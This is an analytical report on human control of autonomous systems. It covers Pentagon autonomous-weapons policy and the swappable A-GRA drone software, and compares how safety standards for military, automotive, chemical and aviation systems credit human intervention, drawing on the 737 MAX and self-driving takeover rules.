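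CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out ahead of the 2023 revision that the policy doesn't ban autonomous weapons and never uses the phrase "human in the loop", despite a widespread belief that it requires one. Michael Horowitz, the official responsible for the revision, confirmed to Breaking Defense (2023) that the new version doesn't prohibit the development of any particular weapon system either.

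What the directive does is sort weapons by the operator's role in choosing targets, and send some of them to senior officials for review.

| Class | What the operator does | Does it need senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Selects the target or a specific group of targets. The weapon may find candidates, track them, time the shot and home in. | No, if the weapon has no mode designed for autonomous operation |
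| Operator-supervised autonomous | Activates the weapon, watches, and can stop an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. | Yes, except for some defensive uses against objects such as incoming missiles |
| Other autonomous | Activates the weapon, which then selects and engages targets itself. | Yes, except for non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects (such as jamming) |

A semi-autonomous weapon should engage only targets that an operator has selected, whereas supervision only lets an operator stop a weapon. The 2012 version also barred a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform from choosing new targets itself if it lost contact.

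Weapons that need the review go through it twice. Before formal development, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering check that the design allows appropriate human judgment. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering, and the group looks at test results, training and operating procedures. Lawyers review the weapon at both stages.

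The officials also check that the weapon will complete its engagements within the time and area that its commander and operator intended or, if it can't, will end the engagement or request further input from the operator. This is the closest the directive comes to an approval step, and it takes effect only when the weapon is about to exceed those limits. A weapon that stays within them needs no further input, even if they cover a large area and a long time.

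Outsiders can't tell how strict the review is in practice. Pentagon statements before 2023 implied that no weapon had ever gone through it. According to Breaking Defense (2023), this could mean either that no proposed weapon had met the criteria for review or that any that did had received a waiver. The deputy secretary can waive most of the review "in cases of urgent military need".

Tan (2026) writes in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that some weapons can already run fully autonomously but count as semi-autonomous in the field only because of doctrine and policy. This is a further weakness of the classification, because the operator's target selection in such a weapon is a setting that someone can change without rebuilding the weapon.

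### The directive's status in late 2026

President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11) on 5 June 2026. According to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), the memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required annual reviews after that. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) presents the annual reviews as a way to keep pace with AI.

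The 90 days ended on 3 September. The January 2023 text seems to be the latest public version, but it isn't clear from the public record whether the Department has issued the new one, so the rules described above may already be out of date.

Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary a week after the memorandum, worried that a fast rewrite would shorten testing or reduce commanders' ability to exercise judgment. He thought the 2023 procedures ensured that weapons work as intended, stay within a geographic area, can be terminated and resist manipulation by an enemy. Only termination requires a person to act while the weapon is running, since people set and test the other limits beforehand.

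According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, NSPM-11 requires "controllability", meaning that people can monitor a system's outcomes and take corrective action. This covers supervision and override, but a system could be fully controllable in this sense without ever requiring human approval.

Some members of Congress want to move the matter from policy into law. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reported on a provision in the annual defence bill to keep human authority over lethal force. A Senate panel also approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The defence bill would also write some of the directive's testing rules into law. But NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* found that the bill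 doesn't detail what human judgment would look like, so the term would be as vague in law as it is in the directive. In October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging Congress to include such guardrails.

Diplomatic language is even vaguer. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That wording fits every class in the table above, since each involves a human at some point, even if only to switch the weapon on.

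The Pentagon is creating an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its drone efforts under one headquarters. The command should begin operating by 1 October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). By then the directive should have had its first annual review and its rewrite.

### A-GRA: swappable software for combat drones

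The US Air Force is developing collaborative combat aircraft, uncrewed jets that will fly alongside crewed fighters. Their software follows the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA), which is government-owned and dates from at least 2024, according to Defense One's *Flight tests validate mix-and-match approach to robot-wingman autonomy*.

A-GRA separates "mission autonomy", the software that decides how to carry out a task, from the aircraft and its safety-critical flight software. It standardises the interface between them, so one company's autonomy software can fly another company's aircraft. Open Arsenal's *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)*, the project's public page, advertises software that can move between aircraft "in hours rather than months". It cites speed, competition, lower cost and independence from any single supplier as reasons.

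In February 2026 the Air Force announced that it had A-GRA working with two pairs of companies. RTX Collins supplied software called Sidekick for General Atomics' YFQ-42A, and Shield AI supplied Hivemind for Anduril's YFQ-44A. The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Integrates Open-Architecture for Mission Autonomy on CCAs* (2026), drawing on General Atomics' statement, describes a clear human role in the Sidekick flight. Someone activated the autonomy software from a ground console, and an operator then sent mission commands directly to the aircraft, which carried them out for more than four hours.

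This is good evidence that an operator's commands can pass through an A-GRA system and that the aircraft will follow them, but not that A-GRA requires an operator. Shield AI says Hivemind takes "the role of a human pilot or operator" and can complete missions without direct human intervention. A-GRA, now used in working aircraft, is therefore neutral in the same way as DoDAF's "performer". It can host software built around an operator's commands as well as software that its maker offers as a replacement for the operator.

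In a later test, the YFQ-44A flew under Hivemind and then switched to Anduril's own software, Lattice, during the same flight. Northrop Grumman's Model 437 test aircraft similarly switched between Hivemind and the company's Prism software. For the Air Force, these flights prove that it can change suppliers quickly, but they also raise an oversight problem that older aircraft didn't have. If an operator has told Hivemind to request approval before engaging anything north of a river, and that limit is stored only in Hivemind, it no longer applies once Lattice takes over. Any approval the operator gave a minute earlier might also be lost, or carry over to software that interprets it differently.

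Open Arsenal doesn't specify whether the "hours rather than months" include retesting the software and retraining the operator. If they cover only the technical connection, an operator could find on the day of a mission that the aircraft responds differently to familiar commands. But fast swaps could also help oversight, because engineers could replace a faulty program within a day.

### What is public about human control in A-GRA

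Public material on A-GRA contains no requirement for human control. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* discusses suppliers, speed and algorithms, but doesn't mention an operator's powers. This is weak evidence about the architecture, since a press release about procurement would be unlikely to list safety interlocks.

The detailed interface specification doesn't appear to be public. Outsiders therefore don't know:

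- whether A-GRA defines messages for asking, granting and refusing approval to use a weapon;
- whether every compliant program must obey a command to stop;
- where the system stores an operator's limits when one program replaces another;
- what the aircraft may do with its weapons after it loses contact.

It is also unclear how the Pentagon has classified these aircraft under Directive 3000.09, or whether any has gone through senior review. According to DefenseScoop, the Pentagon has said little about how it applies the directive to specific weapons.

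The US Navy has been more open with its equivalent, the Unmanned Maritime Autonomy Architecture (UMAA), and has publicly released interface documents. Much like A-GRA, UMAA is meant to let the Navy combine modules from different suppliers, in this case on uncrewed boats and submarines. It divides a vessel's software into eight functions, including manoeuvring, mission management, communications, and sensors and effectors.

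UMAA covers the autonomy on board the vessel. The Navy treats command and control, where the operator normally works, as a separate part of the wider system. UMAA also has to support missions with constant, intermittent or no communication. A submarine deep in the ocean can't communicate by radio, so an architecture that made every action wait for an operator wouldn't work for some of the vessels UMAA covers. The Navy can still require operator approval for a particular vessel or weapon, but that requirement has to come from outside UMAA's general scope.

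UMAA's message definitions are published, so critics can search them for an approval step and argue about what they find, but for A-GRA they have only press releases to examine.

### Should the rule be in the policy or in the architecture?

Supporters of leaving human control to policy can argue that weapons differ too much for a single rule. A ship's gun may have only seconds to hit an incoming missile, while a drone following a lorry through a town usually leaves time for an operator to approve a strike. An interface that required approval before every shot would make the gun useless, but loosening that requirement to suit the gun would make it too weak for the drone. A policy can treat the two separately, as the directive does through its exemptions.

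Enemy jamming strengthens this case. CSIS notes that most of today's unmanned systems depend on a continuous link to an operator and become useless without it. If an aircraft needs live approval to fire, an enemy can stop it from firing by cutting the link. People are also scarce, and a Ukrainian or Russian strike with one small drone typically takes three to six people. Requiring an operator to press a button doesn't ensure that they exercise judgment, as the operator with six drones shows. Policy, unlike a message format, can require training, sensible workloads and named officials who answer for the decision.

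However, a policy works only if people follow it and don't change it. Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, reported that a congressional watchdog found Pentagon weapons and other AI projects don't always closely follow the Department's AI guidelines. Those guidelines are separate from Directive 3000.09, but the same organisation has to apply both. The directive also allows waivers, and the president ordered its replacement within 90 days. These problems are more serious when engineers can swap software programs in mid-flight, because a setting that satisfied reviewers in one program may not exist in the next.

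Suppliers also cannot easily impose human control themselves. According to the Arms Control Association, Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its AI models in fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon responded with "unprecedented coercive actions" against the company. NSPM-11 now directs agencies to ensure that no company can, without prior approval, disable or modify an AI system the military depends on.

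A built-in rule could let an operator authorise shots in advance instead of approving each one live. The aircraft's weapon-release system, which is separate from the swappable autonomy software, could block any shot without a valid authorisation from an operator. The authorisation would name a target or type of target, an area and an expiry time. An operator could send it before the aircraft entered a jammed area, and it would survive a change of autonomy software because it would be stored outside that software. This answers much of the jamming objection, though an aircraft whose authorisation expired while it was out of contact would still have to hold fire.

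This design has two problems. An authorisation for "any vehicle, anywhere in this province, until Friday" would pass the check, even though it is so broad that it amounts to switching the weapon on. The release system also has to verify that a person sent the authorisation. CSIS expects that software directing whole groups of drones will soon select targets without an operator in the loop, and argues that the directive should cover such software as well as the munitions. If that software held the authorisation key, the aircraft would accept its orders as if they came from a commander. JAUS has the same weakness because its authority codes don't distinguish people from programs.

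For strike aircraft like these, the case for building in the check still looks stronger. Policy would still set how broad an authorisation may be for each weapon and who may issue one, which is what it does best. The architecture would only guarantee that no weapon fires without one. A government that owns the architecture could still remove the check, but it would have to change the release system on every type of aircraft, which is harder to do quietly than changing a setting. The Air Force could also test the check in a flight much like one it has already made, by setting a limit, swapping the autonomy software in the air, and seeing whether the aircraft still stays within the limit.

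## How do safety assurance levels depend on a person who can step in?

DeLuca and Vega point out in *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR)* (2024) that Directive 3000.09 refers to a separate standard, MIL-STD-882E, for the safety engineering of autonomous weapons. Under this standard, as under those for cars, chemical plants and aircraft, a function may have a lower assurance level if a person can step in.

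### From a hazard to a list of checks

The Department of Defense's MIL-STD-882E, *System Safety* (2012), assesses hardware risk by combining the severity of a possible accident with its probability. Engineers can't work out a program's chance of failure from historical data, so for software the standard replaces probability with the degree of control that the software has over the hardware.

Suppose the US Army buys the grocery robot to carry supplies, and a fault in its software might send it into the path of a car. The analysis has four steps:

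1. Engineers rate the severity of the worst result. An accident that could kill someone is "catastrophic", and one that could cause permanent partial disability or put three people in hospital is "critical". Two lower categories cover lesser harm.
2. They assign a software control category from 1 (autonomous) to 5 (no safety impact).
3. They look up both ratings in a table, which gives a criticality index from 1 to 5.
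4. The index sets the level of rigour, meaning the minimum analysis and testing.

The table below applies the control categories to the robot's road crossing.

| Control category | How the robot crosses | Index if catastrophic | Index if critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | By itself, with no possibility of a planned, safe intervention | 1 | 1 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | By itself, but an independent safety mechanism has time to stop it, or the software shows a warning and the operator must act at once | 1 | 2 |
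| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Only after a "control entity" completes the command, with independent backups for each known hazard | 2 | 3 |
| 4. Influential | Under an operator's control, with software that offers information but doesn't need the operator to act on it to avoid an accident | 3 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | Without any involvement of this software | 5 | 5 |

Index 1 requires engineers to analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and to carry out in-depth safety testing. Index 2 drops the code analysis, and index 3 also drops the design analysis. Index 4 requires only safety-specific testing, and index 5 requires nothing.

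If the crossing could kill someone, an operator's ability to step in, which Baum and Laux call a switch, doesn't reduce the builder's work, because categories 1 and 2 both give index 1. Requiring an operator to complete each command, which they call a gate, can help lower the index to 2, so the builder can skip the code analysis. For a critical hazard, a switch is enough for the builder to skip it.

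If a builder leaves the checks for index 1 unfinished, the program manager must record a high risk and decide whether to pay for the work or seek formal acceptance of that risk. The standard therefore doesn't forbid removing the operator, but doing so makes approval harder or more expensive.

### The "control entity" may be another program

The definitions of categories 1 and 3 refer to a control entity, which need not be a person. *Assessing the Software Control Autonomy of System Functions in Safety-Critical Systems* (Tran, Tran and Tran, 2022) interprets the outside actor that prevents an accident as "hardware, software, or a human". The Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Safety Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2007) had already defined an "authorized entity" as an operator or a control element. It explained that a human controller "may no longer be a valid assumption" as autonomy increases.

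A second program that confirms the first one's commands could therefore lower the index just as an operator could. This can improve safety, since an independent automatic brake may react faster than any person. But neither a low index nor a high authority code in JAUS is evidence that a person is involved.

Category 3 also depends on independence, which many human operators would lack. Tran and colleagues take independence to mean that controllers get their data from different sources, make their own decisions and fail separately. An operator who watches the road through the robot's own camera does not meet the first condition.

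The standard doesn't explain how to decide whether somebody has time to intervene. Tran and colleagues found little guidance elsewhere and proposed a method in which every function starts in category 1 and moves down only if its control structure fits a lower category. This default is sensible because anyone who claims that an operator can help has to show it. However, the standard doesn't include this method.

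There is also money at stake. Smith (2018), in *Verifying Software Control Categories (SCCs) Using Quantitative Fault Tree Analyses (FTAs)*, lists "operator verification" among the design changes that can lower the control category, and notes that this may save resources on complex tasks such as code analysis. He estimates the category by assuming that the software always fails and then calculating the chance of an accident. If the only remaining safeguard is an operator who errs once in 1,000 times, the result is:

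1 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000

Smith treats this as the boundary of category 2. If the operator errs one time in ten, the result is 1/10, and by Smith's rule of thumb engineers need further analysis to decide whether the software is really autonomous. The one in 1,000 figure is assumed rather than measured, so an optimistic guess about the operator could put the software in the wrong category.

These software tables don't seem to have changed since 2012. The Department of Defense issued Change 1 in September 2023 to cover civilian harm, but Hales (2023) doesn't list the tables among the edits in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*. The plan behind Change 1 called for weapon features such as a pre-planned abort after launch, but the edits only add a general mention of civilian harm requirements to the examples of what a programme should identify. According to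 DeLuca and Vega (2024) in *MIL-STD-882E*, a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard by October 2024, and a full revision was possible but undecided. The Department of the Air Force (2026) was still citing Change 1 in May 2026.

### ISO 26262: could the driver avoid the crash?

ISO 26262, the main standard for faults in the electronics and software of road vehicles, separately rates how well people can act to avoid harm. Some engineers also want to use it on military projects. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) argues that the military standard, MIL-STD-882E, defines few specific measures for each level of risk.

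Engineers give each hazard three ratings:

- Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries).
- Exposure runs from E0 to E4 and covers how often the vehicle is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous. E4 can mean more than a tenth of its operating time.
- Controllability runs from C0 to C3. At C1, at least 99% of drivers or other road users can usually avoid the harm. At C2 it is at least 90%, and at C3 it is fewer.

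Together these ratings give an automotive safety integrity level from A to D, where D is the strictest. If no rating is zero, the standard's table works like a sum. A total of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. A lower total needs only normal quality management.

Suppose a cruise control fault that makes a car accelerate on a motorway is rated S3 and E4. If fewer than 90% of drivers could brake in time, the fault is also rated C3, so the total is 3 + 4 + 3 = 10 and the level is D. At C2 the level falls to C, and at C1 it falls to B.

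ISO 26262 gives only partial credit for a driver's ability to prevent crashes. Its suggested limit for dangerous random hardware failures is one per 100 million hours at level D and one per 10 million hours at levels C and B. A driver who prevents 99 of every 100 crashes therefore loosens this limit by only a factor of 10, even though the driver reduces crashes by a factor of 100.

The evidence that drivers can cope can be weak. Under ISO 26262 guidance, a test in which all 20 drivers cope can support a C2 rating. But if only 86% of drivers could cope, all 20 would still succeed about 5% of the time (0.86 to the power of 20). The test therefore shows with 95% confidence only that at least about 86% of drivers can cope, which is below the 90% in the definition of C2. Showing the 99% needed for C1 in the same way would take about 300 drivers without a single failure, so engineers usually have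 to justify a C1 rating another way.

Controllability doesn't disappear when there is no driver, because it covers everyone involved. A pedestrian might jump out of the way, and a passenger might have a stop button. But engineers could rarely show that such people would avoid 90% of the crashes, so the cautious rating is C3. The cruise control software that needed level B with an alert driver now needs level D, even though nobody has changed a line of it. Partly automated cars are harder to rate, because the driver is present but may have stopped paying attention. (The levels of driving automation assign the driver a role but don't measure how well people perform it.)

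Raising a function from level B to D doesn't by itself replace everything the driver did. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, while a separate standard, ISO 21448, covers cars that behave dangerously with nothing broken, for example because the software mistakes a lorry for open sky. Drivers catch some of those errors too.

### IEC 61511: a factor of ten for answering an alarm

Oil refineries and chemical plants have long relied on operators to respond to alarms. IEC 61511 covers the automatic safety systems that detect dangerous conditions in these plants and shut the process down. Engineers usually count the layers of protection between a fault and an accident and estimate how much each reduces the risk.

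Engineers commonly credit an operator's response to an alarm with reducing the risk by a factor of ten, which assumes that the operator fails one time in ten. IEC 61511 allows no more than the same factor for any protection that runs through the plant's ordinary control system, including its alarms. To claim more, engineers have to build the alarm to the standard of a safety system. Even the factor of ten applies only if whatever caused the problem does not also disable the alarm, and if the operator has training, a written response and enough time, often at least ten minutes.

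Suppose a reactor would overheat dangerously once every ten years without protection, and the plant's target is once in 5,000 years. The protection layers must together reduce the risk by a factor of 500. If an operator reduces it by a factor of 10, the automatic shutdown must reduce it by a factor of 50, which falls within safety integrity level (SIL) 1. Without the operator, the shutdown must provide the full factor of 500, which requires SIL 2, one level higher.

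By this measure Smith's operator is a hundred times as reliable as one in a chemical plant. His figure was a nominal value for sample calculations, and a simple check may well be easier than diagnosing an overheating reactor. Even so, anyone who uses the figure for a real system should have evidence from that system's own operators. The grocery robot's assumed 99% operator success rate needs the same support, because it is also well above the rate usually credited in a chemical plant, and the robot's operator may have eight seconds to act instead of ten minutes.

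### How crew workload affects aviation software

Aviation regulators classify failures by their effects on the aircraft, its occupants and its crew. DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, assigns software a level based on the worst failure it could cause or contribute to.

| Failure class | Typical effect on the crew | Software level | Objectives to meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Pilots usually can't prevent the loss of the aircraft | A | 71 |
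| Hazardous | Workload or distress so high that nobody can rely on the crew to do its tasks accurately | B | 69 |
| Major | Significantly more work | C | 62 |
| Minor | Slightly more work | D | 26 |
| No effect | None | E | 0 |

The difference between levels is larger than the number of objectives suggests. At level C, tests have to run every statement in the program. At level A, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself, and independent reviewers have to check more of the work.

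In this system, the severity rating depends partly on the crew. If assessors believe that pilots will cope with a failure, they can rate it as only adding to their workload, even if it would destroy the aircraft without their intervention. MIL-STD-882E separates severity from the possibility of human intervention. *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018), a guide from the US armed forces' joint software safety authorities, tells engineers to use a failure's "unmitigated severity" and to consider separately who could intervene.

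### The pilots Boeing assumed

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which tended to push its nose up when it flew at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. During manual flight with the flaps up, a high reading from a single angle-of-attack sensor was enough to activate it. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS started again five seconds later.

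Boeing rated an unintended activation in normal flight as "major". The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, examined that rating after two crashes. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing had assumed that pilots would:

- readily recognise the unwanted movement and counteract it with the normal controls, without a specific procedure;
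- need no exceptional skill or strength;
- act immediately to reduce the force on the controls;
- follow the emergency procedures they had memorised.

Boeing used these assumptions for all its models. They were consistent with Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulations and guidance, which allowed the company to count on pilots responding promptly and correctly.

Boeing tested in a simulator how pilots responded to the stabiliser's movement, but not to the other effects of a faulty sensor. In a real failure, the captain's control column would also shake to warn of a stall, and alerts would show that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. When Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds in 2016, pilots assessed the hazard in the simulator again, and its rating stayed the same.

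The same kind of sensor fault then occurred on three flights. On the first, a Lion Air crew countered several MCAS activations before cutting off the electric trim, which stopped MCAS. The captain switched the trim back on, the problem returned, and he switched it off again. The crew flew on, trimming the aircraft manually, and landed safely.

On the aircraft's next flight, in October 2018, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. A different crew countered all but the last few of these movements, and all 189 people on board died. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines crew apparently did use the cutout switches, but the aircraft was still out of trim, so the pilots had to keep pulling back on the controls. Flight data suggest they later turned the electric trim back on. MCAS activated once more, and 157 people died.

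The NTSB found that the crews responded differently and that none of their responses matched Boeing's assumptions, including that of the crew that landed safely. Three flights are too few to estimate how often pilots would fail, but they are strong evidence against assuming that any trained crew will respond promptly and correctly. NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt pointed to the "multiple alarms and alerts" that the pilots faced, and said that the report didn't analyse the pilots' actions.

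The "major" rating mattered most for the hardware. Under the FAA's fail-safe principle, no single failure may lead to a catastrophe, so a "catastrophic" rating would have ruled out a design in which one bad sensor could make MCAS act against the pilots. The FAA (2022) later listed three properties of the design as separate safety issues: the single sensor, the repeated commands and the amount of control MCAS had over the trim.

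A stricter software level might not have helped much by itself. MCAS followed its requirements when it received a false reading, so even a perfect analysis of the code would have found that the code matched the requirements. Under MIL-STD-882E, the failure would have been classified as catastrophic and assigned index 1 whether or not the pilots had time to intervene. An assumption about pilots could not then have lowered the level, but engineers would still have needed to notice that the requirements were dangerous.

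### What the regulator didn't know

The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of aviation authorities from several countries, examined how the FAA had approved the design. It delivered its report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), that October. According to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019), the panel concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's work on it properly. The panel also found "undue pressures" on the Boeing employees to whom the FAA had delegated certification work.

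AVweb's *Review Panel* adds that nobody had evaluated MCAS as a complete and integrated function during certification. This probably made the assumption about pilots harder to challenge. A reviewer who considered only one unwanted stabiliser movement could reasonably have agreed that pilots would handle it. To doubt the "major" rating, the reviewer would have needed to know that one sensor could cause repeated movements and confusing alerts at the same time.

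The panel blamed the people applying FAA certification requirements and also found that the requirements hadn't kept up with increasingly complex aircraft systems, according to Roll Call's *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification* (2019).

The NTSB's recommendations would keep pilots in the safety assessment but require better evidence of how they respond to failures. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) reported that the board wanted "robust tools and methods" for checking assumptions about how pilots handle dangerous failures. The board also wanted changes to designs, procedures or training where pilots might not act as the manufacturer expects. It called for similar reviews of most other passenger aircraft.

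### Do the standards already put design first?

Defenders of these standards can reply that the standards already treat people as a weak safeguard. MIL-STD-882E ranks five ways to deal with a hazard, from most to least effective: eliminating it through design, changing the design to reduce the risk, adding protective devices, providing warnings, and using signs, procedures, training and protective equipment. Engineers should avoid relying on the last group alone for catastrophic or critical hazards, and they cannot rate a hazard as "eliminated" on the basis of training or warnings.

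Removing the person also means that builders in each field need stronger evidence of safety. The robot moves into category 1, the car's controllability rating goes to C3, and the chemical plant loses its factor of ten. An aircraft failure would be classed as more severe if there were no pilot to absorb the extra work. This discourages builders from removing the operator.

This is a good reply to the charge that the standards prefer people to better engineering, but the ranking has exceptions. Under MIL-STD-882E, engineers can move down the list when a design fix isn't feasible, and they reduce risk within limits of cost, schedule and performance. The warning against relying on training alone is also worded as a recommendation ("should") rather than a requirement ("shall").

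The higher burden of proof also gives builders a reason to keep a person in the analysis even if that person can do little, since paying someone to watch forty robots may cost less than analysing the code of one. The ranking doesn't solve the problem seen in the 737 MAX, where an assumption about pilots lowered the hazard class before anyone decided how much protection the design needed.

Assessors could reduce this problem by working out the level twice, once with the person and once without. The cruise control fault would be rated B with the driver and D without. A manufacturer that wanted to use level B would then have to show that real drivers, distracted and surrounded by other alarms, can do what the rating assumes. If it couldn't, it would have to build the software to level D.

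## What do levels of automation say about who takes over?

A level of automation, unlike an assurance level, describes how a person and a machine divide a job. On some scales, this includes who takes over when the machine can't continue, so a system's level can make someone responsible for other people's lives.

### Ten levels for underwater robots

Many later scales descend from one for remotely controlled submersibles. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how a person could operate such vehicles and their mechanical arms with a computer's help. Engineers couldn't yet build robots that did underwater work alone, so the practical designs lay somewhere between manual control and full automation. The scale divides that range into ten levels:

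1. The human decides, then hands the task to the computer to carry out.
2. The computer offers options.
3. The computer also recommends one of them.
4. The computer selects an action, and the human may or may not take it.
5. The computer selects an action and carries it out if the human approves.
6. The computer tells the human what it will do, in time for the human to stop it.
7. The computer acts and always reports afterwards.
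8. The computer acts and reports only if the human asks.
9. The computer acts and decides whether to report.
10. The computer decides whether to act at all, and whether to report.

Baum and Laux would call Level 5 a gate and Level 6 a switch. But no level specifies who acts if the computer fails partway through a task. Sheridan's laboratory at MIT treated that as a separate engineering problem. One of its experimental robot arms had a "takeover" state, because the control stick and the arm could be in different positions when the operator took back control. A driver who grabs the steering wheel mid-bend has much the same problem.

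### J3016 separates driving from the fallback

The levels of driving automation cover failure. They come from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually called J3016 and first issued in 2014.

J3016 calls the moment-to-moment work of operating a car in traffic the "dynamic driving task". This includes steering, controlling speed, watching the road, responding to what happens there, planning manoeuvres and signalling, but not choosing a destination. The fallback is a separate job that begins when the automation fails or is about to leave the conditions its makers designed it for. Someone then has to drive the car or bring it to a stable stop, called a "minimal risk condition".

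| Level | Who steers and controls speed? | Who watches the road and responds? | Who performs the fallback? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 1 | Driver and system | Driver | Driver |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver |
| 3 | System | System | Fallback-ready user |
| 4 | System, in limited conditions | System | System |
| 5 | System, wherever a typical driver could drive | System | System |

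Between Levels 2 and 3, the job of watching the road passes from the driver to the system. Someone in the driver's seat who reads a message is neglecting the driving at Level 2 but not at Level 3. Between Levels 3 and 4, the fallback also passes to the system, so the person in the driver's seat becomes a passenger and can sleep.

The user's power to override the system also changes with the level, though the usual summaries leave this out. A Level 3 system must disengage as soon as the user asks. A Level 4 system may delay, for example until it has steered the car out of a fast convoy with gaps too small for a human driver. Its designers may also prevent passengers from performing the fallback, to reduce the risk of a crash. This is reasonable if the system is the safer driver at that moment, but it reduces the person's power to intervene as well as their duty to.

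### The fallback-ready user

At Level 3, the user doesn't have to supervise the car, but must be qualified, able to drive and "receptive" to a request to take over. SAE International compares being receptive to noticing a fire alarm without having listened for it. The user should also notice some failures without an alert. For example, they should respond if a tyre bursts and the car pulls to the left, but they aren't expected to notice that the glass has fallen out of a side mirror.

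SAE states that the person in the driver's seat remains the fallback-ready user after having "improperly fallen asleep", even though it defines a fallback-ready user as receptive, which a sleeping person would seem not to be. The role depends on the car's design and the instructions that come with it, regardless of what the person is doing.

Level 3 therefore defines a fallback-ready user into existence. A manufacturer decides that its system can't always perform its own fallback, and whoever sits in the driver's seat acquires the job. To use the label, the manufacturer doesn't have to show that people can do that job. (Under ISO 26262, engineers would at least have to rate how many drivers could avoid a crash.)

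SAE states that J3016 "imposes no requirements" and that its levels express what the manufacturer intended, because no set of tests could conclusively verify a level. J3016 also mentions that a car might stop in its lane if a Level 3 user never responds, but this function is optional and outside the scope of the levels.

### Ten seconds under UN Regulation 157

A binding rule fills that gap for cars that drive themselves within a motorway lane. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* sets the conditions under which countries approve such cars for sale. UNECE is the UN's Economic Commission for Europe, but countries elsewhere use its vehicle rules as well, and the United Nations (2020) treaty record lists 57 parties to this one. When the system needs the driver back, it follows a fixed sequence:

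1. It issues a "transition demand" and keeps driving.
2. It shuts off any built-in screen that the driver was using for something else, as UNECE explains, and makes the warning more insistent within four seconds.
3. If the driver hasn't taken over, it begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, but no sooner than ten seconds after the demand started. After a severe failure it may begin immediately.
4. It turns on the hazard lights and brakes to a stop, normally at no more than 4 metres per second squared.

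The regulation also requires the car to check that a driver is available. The driver must be in the seat with the belt fastened, and the system must detect at least two signs of availability, such as blinking or deliberate head movements, within the last 30 seconds. If it can't, it warns the driver, and it must issue a transition demand if the driver doesn't respond within 15 seconds. Regulation 157 thus requires manufacturers to check for the receptive user that J3016 assumes, and to plan for that user's absence.

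The original version applied only up to 60 km/h. An amendment recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) raised the limit to 130 km/h and added provisions on changing lanes, but kept the ten-second wait. At 60 km/h, a car with an unresponsive driver travels about 167 metres during the wait and another 35 while braking as hard as the rule normally allows. At 130 km/h, it travels 361 metres during the wait and 163 while braking, a total of more than half a kilometre. A driver may not need longer to look up at the higher speed, but has much more road to assess.

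### Can people take over in time?

Experiments suggest that ten seconds is enough for most drivers to take hold of the controls. Zhang and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies and found an average takeover time of about 2.7 seconds. But in a simulator study by Eriksson and Stanton (2017), 26 drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control when nothing urgent was happening. Some of them were probably in no hurry, so the longest times may overstate the danger.

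Drivers may also drive poorly just after they take the wheel. Gold and colleagues (2013) gave drivers either five or seven seconds' warning of an obstacle, and those with less time reacted faster but generally made worse decisions. Merat and colleagues (2014) found that drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering after a takeover. Most such experiments use simulators and volunteers who know that a takeover is coming, so drivers on a dull commute may well do worse.

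The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had explained why in "Ironies of Automation" (1983), a paper about industrial plants. Designers automate the tasks they understand and leave operators with the ones they can't automate, which tend to be the hardest. Operators then lose the practice they need for those tasks. She also cited research showing that even motivated people can't watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. So the more reliable the automation is, the more training its operators may need.

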